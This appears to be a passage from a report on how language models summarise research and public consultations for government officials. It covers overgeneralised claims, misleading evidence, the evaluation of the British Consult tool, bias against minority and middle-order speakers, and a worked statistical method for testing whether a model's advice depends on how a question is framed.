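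Participants judged generics to apply more widely than the same findings in the past tense, by 0.36 points, or with a hedge, by 0.30 points. Psychologists rated generics as applying less widely than laypeople did, by about 0.3 points, and biomedical researchers by about 0.5 points. Experts from outside the sciences did not differ significantly from laypeople, though there were few of them. An official with a degree in law or history might therefore read a generic about housing more broadly than the researcher who wrote it.

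The same study put the questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each. Both rated generics as more widely applicable than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points, and as much more credible. When asked how to report a significant finding with a medium effect, 64 per cent of the human participants preferred "this study suggests" and 6 per cent preferred the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52 per cent of its answers, often with the explanation that it was clearer for non-experts. DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests".

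Fifty chats with one model all sample the same system, so they provide less evidence than answers from 50 people would. But the pattern fits the earlier results. If a model's training has linked generics with clear and credible writing, the model will tend to produce them, and lay readers will interpret them more broadly than specialists do.

Participants rated past-tense claims as slightly more credible than generics, though writers may fear that caution will make them seem less credible. Participants did trust hedged claims less, and many found "might" too vague to be informative. For the invented trial, the best choice may be a sentence such as "In a trial in two cities, families offered a lawyer lost their homes less often", which limits the claim without sounding evasive.

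### From papers to policy briefs

A policy brief condenses a research paper for decision-makers, so its writer has to say what should be done, which the paper may not. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of writing using 85 papers whose researchers had also published a policy brief on the same work. The papers came from four *Nature* journals, on energy, climate, cities and sustainability, and from the *Journal of Health and Social Behavior*.

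The test has 18 tasks in five groups. Models complete or reorder passages; classify sentences and answer questions about science; summarise parts of a paper; write part or all of a brief; and check claims against the research. The researchers tested 13 models and found that even those that were strong at the time, such as Grok and DeepSeek-R1, had considerable room for improvement.

Wu and colleagues identified four failings from examples that experts had reviewed. Models left out essential details such as numbers, methods and context, and they invented figures or causal claims. Their language was often too technical or too wordy for officials, and their recommendations tended to be vague and poorly supported by the evidence. The examples cannot show how common each failing is.

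*Sci2Pol* marks a brief down for this last failing, vague recommendations, but Peters and Chin-Yee count a recommendation as an overgeneralisation if the paper did not make one. A model that avoids one fault can easily commit the other. A brief can avoid both by stating the finding, the recommendation and the judgement that connects them: "The trial supports offering lawyers to families with an eviction notice, provided that the local courts work like those in the trial and the council accepts a cost of about £10,000 for each home saved."

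Further training improved the scores. The researchers started with 5.6 million policy documents, ended up with 639 pairs of papers and briefs, and used these to train three open models. The best of the three, with 27 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Some of the gain may come from matching the experts' style. An OpenAI model had rewritten the training briefs to resemble the experts' own, and the test grades models' briefs partly by comparing them with expert briefs. The expert briefs are also an imperfect standard, since researchers summarising their own work may have an interest in making it sound important.

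RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, has tested the narrower skill of judging how faithful a claim is to its source. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which AI systems judged claims that the researchers had written about policy reports. The test used six categories instead of true and false, to separate problems such as unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies and conflicting opinions. The systems put between 48 and 54 per cent of the claims in the right category.

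Random guessing among six equally common categories would be right about 17 per cent of the time, so the systems had some skill. But overall accuracy treats all mistakes alike, and some matter more than others. Calling a partly inaccurate claim accurate is worse than calling it unsupported, which would at least warn an official. RAND calls the results preliminary and concludes that such systems, in their basic form, might need changes and further testing before anyone can rely on them for high-stakes policy work.

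### True evidence about the wrong place or year

A summary can include every limitation of a study and still mislead if the study does not fit the question. An official who asks a model how many tenants lost their homes this year may attach last year's report, or a report on a neighbouring city. Every number in the summary may then be correct, but for the wrong year or city.

*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often misleading evidence leads models to a wrong answer. Its data set has 959 multiple-choice questions, about 400 of them on minimum wages in American states. A typical question is what California's minimum wage was on 1 January 2015. The model may receive the correct figure, the true figure for 2016, or a false statement that the 2016 figure applied in 2015. It can also answer that it has insufficient information.

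The researchers tested six open models on questions that each had answered correctly without any evidence. When they added the true figure for the wrong year, place or subject, the models switched to that wrong answer in 29.3 per cent of cases on average. When they added the false statement instead, the models switched in 75.4 per cent. One model switched in 73 per cent of cases when given the true figure, and excluding it lowers the first average to 20.6 per cent. All six had between 8 and 32 billion parameters and answered without working through the problem first, so larger chatbots may do better.

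When the models were asked separately whether true evidence from the wrong year or place applied to the question, they correctly answered no only 62 per cent of the time, even though the text stated its year or place. Even when a model judged the evidence correctly, it still chose the wrong answer to the question about 20 per cent of the time.

Supplying the right evidence almost solved the problem. When models had both the correct figure and a true figure from elsewhere, they chose the wrong answer in 0.9 per cent of cases. When the other evidence was false, they did so in 21 per cent of cases, mostly when it came before the correct evidence. An official can therefore prevent many of these errors by attaching the document that matches her city and year, even if she leaves others in the prompt.

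Policy questions are less clear-cut than questions about minimum wages. A trial of legal help in another city may be the best evidence a council can get, whereas California's minimum wage in 2016 cannot establish what it was in 2015. The council needs to see the trial's result, where the trial took place, and a reason to think the result would apply in its own area.

### Why people may still prefer a model's summary

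These results seem to conflict with studies in which readers liked model summaries as much as human ones, or more. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes several. In one, from 2023, people preferred model summaries so consistently that the researchers questioned whether conventional research on summarisation was still necessary. In another, readers judged model summaries of news to be about as good as those by professional freelancers.

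Liu and colleagues argue that this result is partly due to how the question was asked, because people asked only which summary is better can choose a fluent one that is missing content. They had people rate human summaries and summaries from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on separate qualities. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness. The GPT and Claude summaries scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human ones for coherence. Overall, the raters ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66 to 90 per cent of cases.

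Checks for invented content can also favour models. Some earlier studies counted anything absent from the source as an error, which penalised human writers because they often add correct background, such as an explanation of a technical term. When Liu and colleagues also checked claims against outside knowledge, they found the human summaries more accurate than the models'.

Both sets of findings can be true because they measure different things. "Legal help prevents homelessness" is easier to read than the full result of the invented trial, and a reader who has not seen the trial cannot tell what is missing. She may prefer the shorter sentence and even rate it as accurate, but someone who compares it with the paper would object to its scope. A model's summary may also be better than a careless press release or no summary at all, which is often the alternative for a small council. A later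 section discusses how far officials rely on such summaries and the loss of minority groups when models summarise public opinion instead of research.

### Which remedies work

Changing a model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, has given contradictory results. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76 per cent compared with a temperature of 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable word, which is nearly equivalent to a temperature of zero, increased the distortion of certainty. The two studies used different models and measured different changes, so both results may be right. Most officials use chatbots that do not let them change the temperature.

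Instructions to the model help only partly. A general demand for accuracy backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, while the prompts that Belem and colleagues tried reduced distortion but did not remove it. Wang and colleagues told models to use only evidence that applied to the question and to abstain otherwise. When the evidence was true but did not apply, the rate of wrong answers of the expected kind fell from 29 to 15 per cent, and abstentions, the right response in this case, rose from 12 to 78 per cent. But when the models had exactly the evidence they needed, the instruction lowered accuracy from 99 to 91 per cent. Peters and Chin-Yee propose a more specific instruction, to report results in the past tense, but did not test it. It would turn "prevents" back into "prevented" but would not restore the size of the effect.

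Checking papers separately looks more promising. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98 per cent of them to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers. Those answers made related papers sound as if they had already settled part of the question. Models recognised most of these overstatements when they checked the full text of each paper separately. When Zyskind assembled answers from the model's direct judgement and these separate checks, 95 per cent included a plain statement that the question was unstudied.

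An official can use the same method with an ordinary chatbot. She can open a new conversation, attach one of the papers cited in the summary, and ask whom the researchers studied, where and for how long, and how large and how uncertain the effect was. If the answers don't match the sentence in the summary, she can correct it. RAND's systems misjudged about half of the claims, which is a reason not to leave the whole check to a model, although sorting claims into six categories is harder than answering questions about a single study. She probably wouldn't have time to read every source, but she could read the one cited for the sentence that the recommendation depends on.

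## Whose views drop out when models summarise consultations and debates

A council can use research to learn what worked elsewhere, and it can ask residents what is happening locally. Suppose it publishes a draft homelessness strategy and 2,000 people reply in writing. Few councillors will read the replies. Most will instead read a few pages listing the main themes. Those pages will frame the problem, because councillors won't see a complaint missing from the list as part of it.

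Models already do much of this work in Britain. The Department for Transport runs about 55 consultations a year, and a single one can draw more than 100,000 free-text responses. *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (Horton, 2026) reports that the department's Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) has cut processing time from months to hours. English councils have tried another tool, PlanAI, on consultations about local plans. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (MHCLG Digital, 2026), a blog post from the housing ministry, describes PlanAI as a powerful aid with large volumes of responses but not a replacement for officers' expertise.

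### How a reply turns into a theme

A tenant responding to a consultation might write, "My landlord gave me notice two weeks after I reported mould, and now I sleep on my sister's sofa." Her reply goes through four steps, any of which can leave out the eviction.

The first step in summarising a consultation is to group similar replies. If a tenant writes that she was evicted after complaining about mould, software may group her reply with hundreds of others that mention mould. Someone then has to name the group. "Poor housing conditions" suggests a need for more inspections, while "evictions after complaints" suggests a need for legal protection. Next, the themes are weighted, usually by counting the replies in each. If only three tenants report such evictions, the theme comes last or drops off the list. A reply from a tenants' association with 500 members also counts as one, unless someone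 decides otherwise. Finally, someone turns the counts into sentences, such as "Many respondents raised concerns about housing conditions", which is accurate but leaves out the evictions.

Consult, the British government tool described earlier, covers the first three steps. It lists common themes in the replies, officials revise the list, and a language model assigns each reply to one or more themes. In a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as fillers, the list initially had a single theme for "all protected characteristics", the traits such as age, disability and race that British equality law protects. Officials split it into one theme for each characteristic. Otherwise, a worry about disabled patients and a worry about ethnic minorities would have counted as the same point.

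The Scottish Government's report on that consultation, *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, shows how the writing step works. It reported "broad support" for some principles, majority agreement with the government's proposals on which procedures belong in each group, and areas where support was lower. Sentences like these compare replies with the government's proposals, so they have no obvious place for a problem the proposals do not address.

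### What agreement with officials measures

The Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, evaluated the tool on the Scottish consultation. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, had six officials check the themes that the tool had assigned to each reply. They measured agreement with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 / (1/recall + 1/precision)

Recall is the share of the official's themes that Consult also assigned, and precision is the share of Consult's themes that the official accepted. If an official assigns the tenant's reply to both mould and eviction, and Consult assigns it only to mould, recall is 0.5, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

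The average F1 was 0.76, and officials changed nothing in 60 per cent of replies. In an earlier test, two officials who coded the same replies had an F1 of 0.81 and chose identical themes 62 per cent of the time. Consult therefore agreed with officials almost as much as the two officials agreed with each other. The Incubator for AI's later *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covered 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. Consult agreed with the reviewers more than they agreed with one another.

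Another government figure makes the tool look better than it is. The press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. Matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. If agreement means giving the same answer, these figures imply that Consult matched each group in 61 to 69 per cent of cases on average, which is still better than 55 per cent but by much less than the press release suggests.

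In the Scottish evaluation, only one official reviewed each reply, and they saw Consult's themes before choosing their own. The median check took 23 seconds. Some of the agreement with Consult may come from officials accepting tolerable themes that they would not have chosen themselves.

Makinson and colleagues care more about the ranking of themes than about exact counts, because they think the ranking is what mainly drives policy recommendations. They found that differences between Consult and the officials had a negligible effect on the ranking. But in their own example, the top theme changed. Consult ranked theme A first with 318 replies and theme B second with 277. After the officials' corrections, B led with 329 and A had 250. The evaluation describes the top three themes as unchanged. They were the same three themes, but in a different order. On two other questions, one theme moved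 five places.

Measuring agreement also does little to show which themes were left off the list. Consult could label a reply "Other" if no theme fitted, but it did so only 47 times, while officials did so 793 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", so the tool had treated a reply with a reason as if it had none. Some of the 793 labels were mistakes or a way to mark negative replies. But officials later found that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's original long list and were lost when it was shortened.

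### When errors depend on who is speaking

An average score can also hide whose replies a model gets wrong. Suppose 100 council tenants and 100 private tenants complain about eviction, and a model misses 40 of the 200 complaints. If it misses 20 from each group, the council sees 80 and 80, and the comparison between the groups still holds. If all 40 come from private tenants, the number of errors is the same, but the council sees 100 and 60 and may conclude that eviction mainly worries council tenants.

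Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found uneven errors of this kind. They studied 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about what parents hoped for their eldest child. Sociologists read 789 of the interviews and marked each answer with codes, such as religious aspirations or low educational ambition. The researchers then gave ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 detailed instructions and four worked examples for each of 19 codes.

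ChatGPT did best of the three language models, with an average F1 of 0.41. Small models trained on the sociologists' coding reached 0.54. The language models also overused most codes, some more than others. In the sociologists' coding, secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones, but in ChatGPT's they were about three times as common. A reader relying on ChatGPT's coding would think these parents much more secular than they were.

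The researchers tested whether each model's mistakes were related to the speaker's characteristics, including refugee status, sex, education and income. They found strong evidence of a relationship in many codes for the language models, but in only one of 19 codes for the small trained models. These errors changed some conclusions. Refugees were significantly more likely than hosts to voice low educational ambitions for their children when the sociologists did the coding, but the difference was reversed and not significant when ChatGPT did it.

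The models are old, and the interviews were unusually hard to code. The interviews dealt with subtle ideas, in languages and circumstances rare in training text, and the models read machine translations. Ashwin and colleagues reach the same conclusion in the version published in *Sociological Methods & Research* in 2025, which also covers Llama 3. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (2026) found that models also struggled with another kind of qualitative material, though it cites studies in which they matched or beat human coders on other tasks. Replies to a British consultation are probably easier than these interviews, but a council can check this only by having people code a sample and comparing the model's errors across groups. Computer Weekly reports that CAT's evaluators did examine demographic bias.

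### How minority opinions fare in a written summary

Officials can also skip the coding and ask a chatbot to summarise the replies. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this with 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as health insurance, tipping and refugees. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated a model's summary. One rating was for representativeness, meaning how well the summary reflected their own perspective.

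The researchers used these ratings to train a small model to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. This let them score summaries from 18 language models against every opinion, from 0 to 1. They then collected 1,000 new opinions on President Trump's tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They defined minority opinions in two ways, first by asking respondents whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and second by using software to pick out opinions whose content was unusual for their topic or for their side of the argument. The table shows how much lower the minority opinions scored for representativeness.

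| Minority opinions | Tariffs | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents thought they differed from most people | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Software found the content unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

A gap of 0.08 equals about two-thirds of a point on the raters' five-point scale, and a gap of 0.02 equals less than a fifth of a point. These differences are modest but consistent. Across all ten questions, unusual opinions scored lower for every model. When the researchers chose the same proportion of opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

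The groups identified by the two definitions overlap by less than 10 per cent. Respondents who felt they were in a minority often wrote hesitantly and made points that many others had also made. One, for example, was unsure what tariffs would do and wanted more data. The software instead picked out respondents with unusual reasoning, such as one who thought tariffs would restart conversations about race.

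Part of the gap could come from the scoring. The trained judge's predictions correlated only moderately with human ratings, at about 0.48, though the figure for the next best judge, a general chatbot, was about 0.20. If the trained judge handles vague or strange opinions badly, it may underrate summaries that include them, and the random comparison would not reveal this.

### Who disappears from a debate

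Readers of a debate summary also need to know who said what, and standard scores for summaries are poor at checking this. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) made up a debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts and Paul calls it a waste of money. When a summary swapped their positions, a common similarity score fell only from 0.79 to 0.72.

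The researchers therefore scored each speaker separately. A model reconstructed what each person had said from the summary alone, and software compared the reconstruction with the original speech. On this measure, swapping John and Paul lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.50. The method also distinguishes inclusion bias, where summaries systematically leave out what some groups said, from hallucination bias, where they attribute to some groups things those groups did not say.

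The study applied its method to 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006, the last period with official translations of the transcripts. Five models summarised each debate. Speaking order had the largest effect on how well the summaries represented each speaker. Claude models represented early speakers best, while two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured the last speakers and left out many in the middle entirely. GPT-5 represented speakers most evenly.

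Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce this bias. Breaking the task into steps worked better. A model first summarised each speech separately under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. It then summarised the entries under each heading across all speeches and combined the results. The scores below, calculated from the study's regression results, show how accurately summaries represented a speaker at each point in a debate.

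| Model and method | First speaker | Middle | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, all at once | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in steps | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, all at once | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, in steps | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4, all at once | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4, in steps | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

With the steps, Claude Sonnet 4 represented speakers in the middle better and the first speaker worse, as we would expect if a summary of limited length divides its space more evenly. The choice of model also matters, since GPT-5 without the steps represented the middle speaker better than Claude Sonnet 4 did with them.

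The remedy did not remove the effects of language and party. Speeches in languages with less text online still fared worse, even when the models worked from official English translations. The researchers suspect that the translations had already lost some content, but the study included few speeches in the rarest languages. Claude's summaries, and Phi-4's when it worked in steps, represented left-of-centre parties more fully, mainly because they included more of what those parties said (inclusion bias). The comparison controlled for speaking order but not for how clearly each member spoke, so differences between the speeches may explain some of the gap.

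The study of American opinions found no effect of order when it tested two models on lists of up to 1,000 comments, possibly because the summaries did not have to name anyone. If a late speaker repeats an earlier point, the summary includes the point but leaves out the late speaker. That may be acceptable for a consultation, but voters who want to know what their representative said need the name. Neither study included summaries written by people, so they cannot show whether a clerk would have been fairer.

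### When leaving out a rare view is fair

A summary of 2,000 replies has to omit most of what people wrote. One American told the researchers that AI helped him ferment kombucha, and policymakers lose nothing if a summary omits that. Another wrote that AI gave her a judgement-free space to talk about trauma, and that she felt alone and unsupported. A summary could easily include her reply under "emotional support", a common theme, but leave out that she felt she had no other help.

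Rarity alone does not determine whether a view belongs in a summary. Councils consult partly to learn how many people hold an opinion, and for that purpose a view held by three people in 2,000 deserves little space. Even a large count shows only what the people who chose to reply think. But councils also consult to learn things they do not know, and a single reply can be enough for that. Suppose one resident writes that the heaters in the council's temporary flats set off the carbon monoxide alarm. Ranked by count, this would be the least important theme in the consultation, but the council should inspect the flats the same day if the report is true.

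A summary can therefore fairly omit a rare view if another theme already covers it, or if the council would act no differently were it true. The kombucha comment can be left out on those grounds, but the report about the heaters has to be kept. The council can put that report on a separate list for someone to check, without believing it or ranking it beside the popular themes. The resident may be mistaken, and a summary that gave every unusual claim its own paragraph would be unreadable and would reward people for inventing claims.

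Checking a sample of replies, as the Scottish officials hoped to do in future, can confirm that a theme is common but is likely to miss rare reports of danger. If officials read a random tenth of the replies, they have a 10 per cent chance of seeing the one about the heaters. If three residents report the problem, the chance of seeing at least one of their replies is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent.

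Whether a person reads a reply can also depend on who wrote it. In the consultation with the 83 per cent figure, experts spent 22 hours checking how Consult had sorted tens of thousands of responses. If that was their total working time, it would cover about 3,400 replies at the Scottish pace. The team also read stakeholders' responses in detail by hand. If the council does the same, someone will read a warning from a tenants' association, but whether anyone reads the same warning from a tenant who belongs to no group may depend on the software.

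People working without a model miss rare reports too. Makinson and colleagues note that officials often draw up themes from a sample because reading everything takes too long, whereas Consult uses every reply. A model could also search all 2,000 replies for any mention of danger, illegal conduct or the loss of a home, and pass each one to an official, however few there were. The Scottish evaluation did not test such a search. Before relying on one, a council could add a few invented reports of harm to a copy of the replies and see how many the model finds.

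## How to test whether a written analysis depends on its framing

An official can add invented replies to a consultation to check whether a model notices something she knows is there. She can test a piece of advice in a similar way, by changing how she frames the question and comparing the answers.

Suppose a chatbot recommends free legal help for tenants facing eviction. A single answer can't show whether the recommendation came from the city's records, the user's wording or chance. A framing test separates these influences by asking the model the same policy question under several problem frames, in several wordings, many times. The test uses only questions and answers, so anyone who can use a chatbot can run one.

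### How to run a framing test

1. Fix the decision, including the aim, the budget, the deadline and the evidence.
2. Write three or four problem frames that informed people could defend.
3. Write about five paraphrases of each frame that keep its meaning.
4. Put each paraphrase to the model about ten times, in a new conversation each time.
5. Record which causes, options and affected groups each answer mentions, and what it recommends.
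6. Compare the shift between frames with the variation between paraphrases and between repeats.

The test can use the invented city from earlier, where 100 people become homeless each month and stay homeless for ten months on average. In every prompt, the council wants as few homeless people as possible in the long run and can afford one new programme. Every prompt also includes the same records on evictions, shelter arrivals and lengths of stay. No prompt lists possible programmes, because the test should also show which ones the model proposes by itself.

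Three of the frames can come from the start of this report: personal difficulties, housing supply and tenancy law. A fourth version names no cause, which shows what diagnosis the model supplies when the user doesn't. The frames should differ in emphasis but not in evidence. "Most people in our shelters are addicted" is a factual claim that would change a good adviser's advice. "The health committee is looking at homelessness as a matter of care and support" sets a frame without adding facts about the city.

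It is easy to change a question's meaning when paraphrasing it. "Too few cheap flats are available and more people are homeless as a result. What should the council do?" keeps the meaning of the earlier question about the shortage of cheap flats. "How can we build enough cheap flats to end homelessness?" changes it by specifying building as the remedy. An analyst can check the paraphrases by shuffling them all and asking a colleague to sort them back into frames. Any paraphrase that the colleague puts in the wrong frame, or thinks is a different question, needs rewriting.

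Even small changes in wording can affect a model's answers. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to invent a creature from another planet and scores how novel their answers are. Mistral Large 4's average score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across six wordings of the request. It was the most sensitive model tested, and each new wording had only ten answers, so chance probably explains some of the range. One rewording also mentioned that the creature had "evolved", which arguably changed the task.

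An official can't rely on picking a safe wording. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites a benchmark on which even strong models did much worse with the least favourable of several equivalent prompts, and it was often impossible to predict which prompt that would be. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) covers five models and 120 tasks, and separates changes to vocabulary, sentence structure and word forms. A set of paraphrases should include more than one of these kinds of change, because swapping synonyms alone may miss variation caused by sentence structure.

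*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) cites earlier research finding that irrelevant context can distract models and that they may use the same information less reliably when its position changes. The frames should therefore be about equally long and come at the same point in the prompt. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) compared answers to different versions of a prompt only when the question, the model and the date were the same. An official should likewise turn off any memory of past conversations and finish all her runs within a few days, because developers update chatbots without much notice.

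Before reading the answers, she should decide what to count, including whether legal help, mediation with landlords and a fund for rent arrears all count as eviction prevention. She should record mentions and recommendations in separate columns, since an answer can mention a programme without recommending it. She should also choose one main result in advance, because comparing all six pairs of the four frames on 12 remedies gives 72 comparisons, and a few would probably look striking by chance.

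### A worked example

Testing four frames, with five paraphrases of each frame and ten repeats of each paraphrase, takes 200 runs. Suppose the official's main measure is how often the model recommends eviction prevention, and she planned to compare the personal difficulties frame with the tenancy law frame. The results below are invented.

| Frame | Recommendations in ten runs of each paraphrase | Total out of 50 |
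|---|---|---|
| Personal difficulties | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 6 (12%) |
| Housing supply | 1, 2, 2, 4, 6 | 15 (30%) |
| No cause named | 3, 4, 4, 5, 8 | 24 (48%) |
| Tenancy law | 5, 8, 9, 9, 10 | 41 (82%) |

The two frames differ by 82 − 12 = 70 percentage points. Paraphrases of a single frame also differ, by as much as 50 points under tenancy law, but the least favourable tenancy law paraphrase still produced more recommendations than the most favourable paraphrase about personal difficulties.

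Repeated runs of the same paraphrase also vary. If every tenancy law paraphrase had the same underlying rate of 82 per cent, ten runs would produce at least six recommendations about 98 per cent of the time. One paraphrase produced only five, so its wording may have made a difference, but with five paraphrases, the chance that at least one would score that low by luck is about one in ten.

### Why runs with the same wording must be grouped

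The ten runs of each paraphrase share its wording, so the 50 runs under each frame are not independent. If one paraphrase contains a phrase that the model associates with lawyers, that phrase shifts all ten of its runs in the same direction. The standard formula for comparing two shares assumes independent runs, so the 95 per cent confidence interval it gives for the gap, 56 to 84 points, is too narrow.

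The simplest correction is to turn each paraphrase into a single number, its share of recommendations, and compare five numbers with five numbers. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the shares under the two frames, then:

standard error = √(s₁²/5 + s₂²/5) = √(0.017/5 + 0.037/5) ≈ 0.104

With so few paraphrases, the interval extends 2.31 standard errors on either side of the gap, from 46 to 94 points. The shift is still large, but the official's estimate of its size is much less precise than it seemed from the first calculation.

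She can check the result without this formula. There are 252 ways to divide ten paraphrases into two groups of five. Dividing them by frame produces the largest possible gap, and only the same division with the labels swapped produces one as large. If the frames made no difference, a gap this big would occur in 2 of 252 cases, or 0.8 per cent.

Statisticians describe the loss of information with an effective number of runs:

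effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of runs under a frame, m is the number of runs per paraphrase, and ρ measures how alike the runs of one paraphrase are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different paraphrases) to 1 (identical). For the tenancy law frame, ρ is about 0.15, so its 50 runs give as much information as about 21 independent runs. If each paraphrase gave the same answer on every run, ρ would be 1 and the 50 runs would give only as much information as five. The topic salience study described earlier also allowed for the effect of each prompt's wording.

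Real models can come close to that extreme. For *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer 20 opinion survey questions in the role of five different people, 50 times for each combination of question and role. In 57 per cent of the combinations, all 50 answers were the same. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model gave 42 in 78 per cent of attempts. A page of policy advice has more room to vary than a multiple-choice answer or a single number. Still, ten identical recommendations may mean only that the model repeats itself, and rewording the question slightly could reverse all ten.

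Extra paraphrases therefore usually narrow the interval more than extra repeats do. If the official used 25 paraphrases of each frame with two repeats of each, the interval would shrink to about 55 to 85 points for the same 200 runs, provided the paraphrases varied as much as the invented ones do. She needs some repeats to measure chance variation, but two or three per paraphrase may be enough.

A small council could write five paraphrases of each of two frames and run each paraphrase once. The ten runs would take perhaps half an hour, but they can detect only very large shifts. If all five runs under one frame recommended eviction prevention and none did under the other, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If four did under one frame and one did under the other, the evidence would be much weaker, because a difference at least that large would occur about one time in five even if the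 frames had no effect.

### How to read the result

A change in recommendation between frames isn't an error if the question itself changed. If the personal difficulties prompts had also said that the council must show results within three months, a model would be right to switch to faster rehousing because, as shown earlier, it does better over that period. A change is also justified if one frame introduces a different aim, such as protecting tenants' right to stay in their homes.

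In the worked example, the aim, budget and records were the same in every run, but the model did not recommend eviction prevention in 9 of 50 runs under the tenancy law frame and in 44 of 50 under the other. If the records support the earlier estimates, eviction prevention is the better programme in the long run. An official who had run only the tenancy law version would then have received good advice without knowing how much it depended on her wording.

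When the prompts named no cause, the model recommended eviction prevention in 24 of 50 runs, which is close to a coin toss. The council should therefore compare the programmes itself instead of looking for the wording that produces the model's true recommendation.

Sometimes changing the frame changes the stated causes but not the recommendation. The answers might attribute the problem to addiction under one frame and to landlords under another, but propose the same fund for rent arrears under both. The council can then rely on the recommendation more than on the explanation, and shouldn't copy the explanation into its strategy. Framing acceptance would produce this pattern if the model repeated the user's diagnosis but based its remedy on the records.

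A small gap between frames is not enough to show that the model is stable. If a test with five paraphrases per frame finds a gap of 5 points with an interval from −20 to 30, it has failed to detect a shift, but the result is still consistent with a 30-point shift, which could easily matter to the council.

### The coverage check

Stability also proves little if every answer leaves out the same option. Suppose none of the 200 answers mentions finding homes for people before they leave prison or hospital. The shift between frames for this remedy would be zero, so a framing test alone would show perfect stability.

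A coverage check compares the causes, options and groups in the answers with a list that people drew up without the model:

coverage = listed items that the answer mentions / all items on the list

Officials must write the list of remedies before anyone reads the answers, or the answers will influence it. They can start with the powers the council has and the programmes that similar cities run, then ask shelter staff, tenants, landlords and probation officers what is missing. Suppose the list has 12 remedies, and the 200 answers together mention ten of them, but the average answer mentions only four. An official who reads a single answer would typically see four remedies, but she could find as many as ten by asking in several ways.

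Grouping runs by wording also matters when a remedy never appears. A remedy appeared in none of 200 runs, but those runs used only 20 wordings, so as many as one in seven similar wordings might still lead the model to mention it.

An answer can reasonably omit some of the 12 remedies on the list, since naming them all in no order would be poor advice. For each missing remedy, the official can use the ranking test described earlier to check whether adding it could change which programme comes first. The list itself may also be incomplete, especially if everyone who helped write it works in the same department.

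She should keep the list, because checking whether an answer mentions each of 12 named remedies is much easier than answering a general question about what it leaves out. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, tested whether models could spot news previews, each made up of a headline and a picture, that misled readers by omission. The models had the full article for comparison, but a version of Qwen with 8 billion parameters caught only 42 per cent of the misleading previews, and one with 235 billion caught 76 per cent. A version of the small model that reasons before answering caught 71 per cent, but about three in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A policy answer has no full article to compare it with, so finding its omissions is probably harder.

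Lists of possible errors can help human readers as well. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) worked with scientists who judged a model's answers about papers they had written themselves. One expert called an answer about equipment tests accurate but incomplete because it left out the main test, from which the team had learned most of its lessons. The researchers sorted such faults into a list of 20 patterns in seven categories and tested it with ten more scientists. They noticed wrong and incomplete answers without the list, but it appeared to help them see errors they had overlooked, such as faulty citations. Ten people are too few to measure how much the list helps, and they had the advantage of knowing the papers.

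### What existing tests measure

Researchers and AI developers have built similar but larger tests, mostly to look for political bias. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) built *IssueBench* from 1.77 million prompts that people had sent to chatbots. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about" a given issue. Each issue has a neutral version, one that calls it good and one that calls it bad. Combining every version with every template gives 2.49 million prompts.

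The researchers used 1,000 of the templates to test ten models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-v3 and Grok-3-mini. Another model placed each answer on a five-point scale from entirely in favour to entirely against, or marked it as a refusal. The table shows the number of issues, out of 212, on which at least half of a model's answers fell at the same point on the scale.

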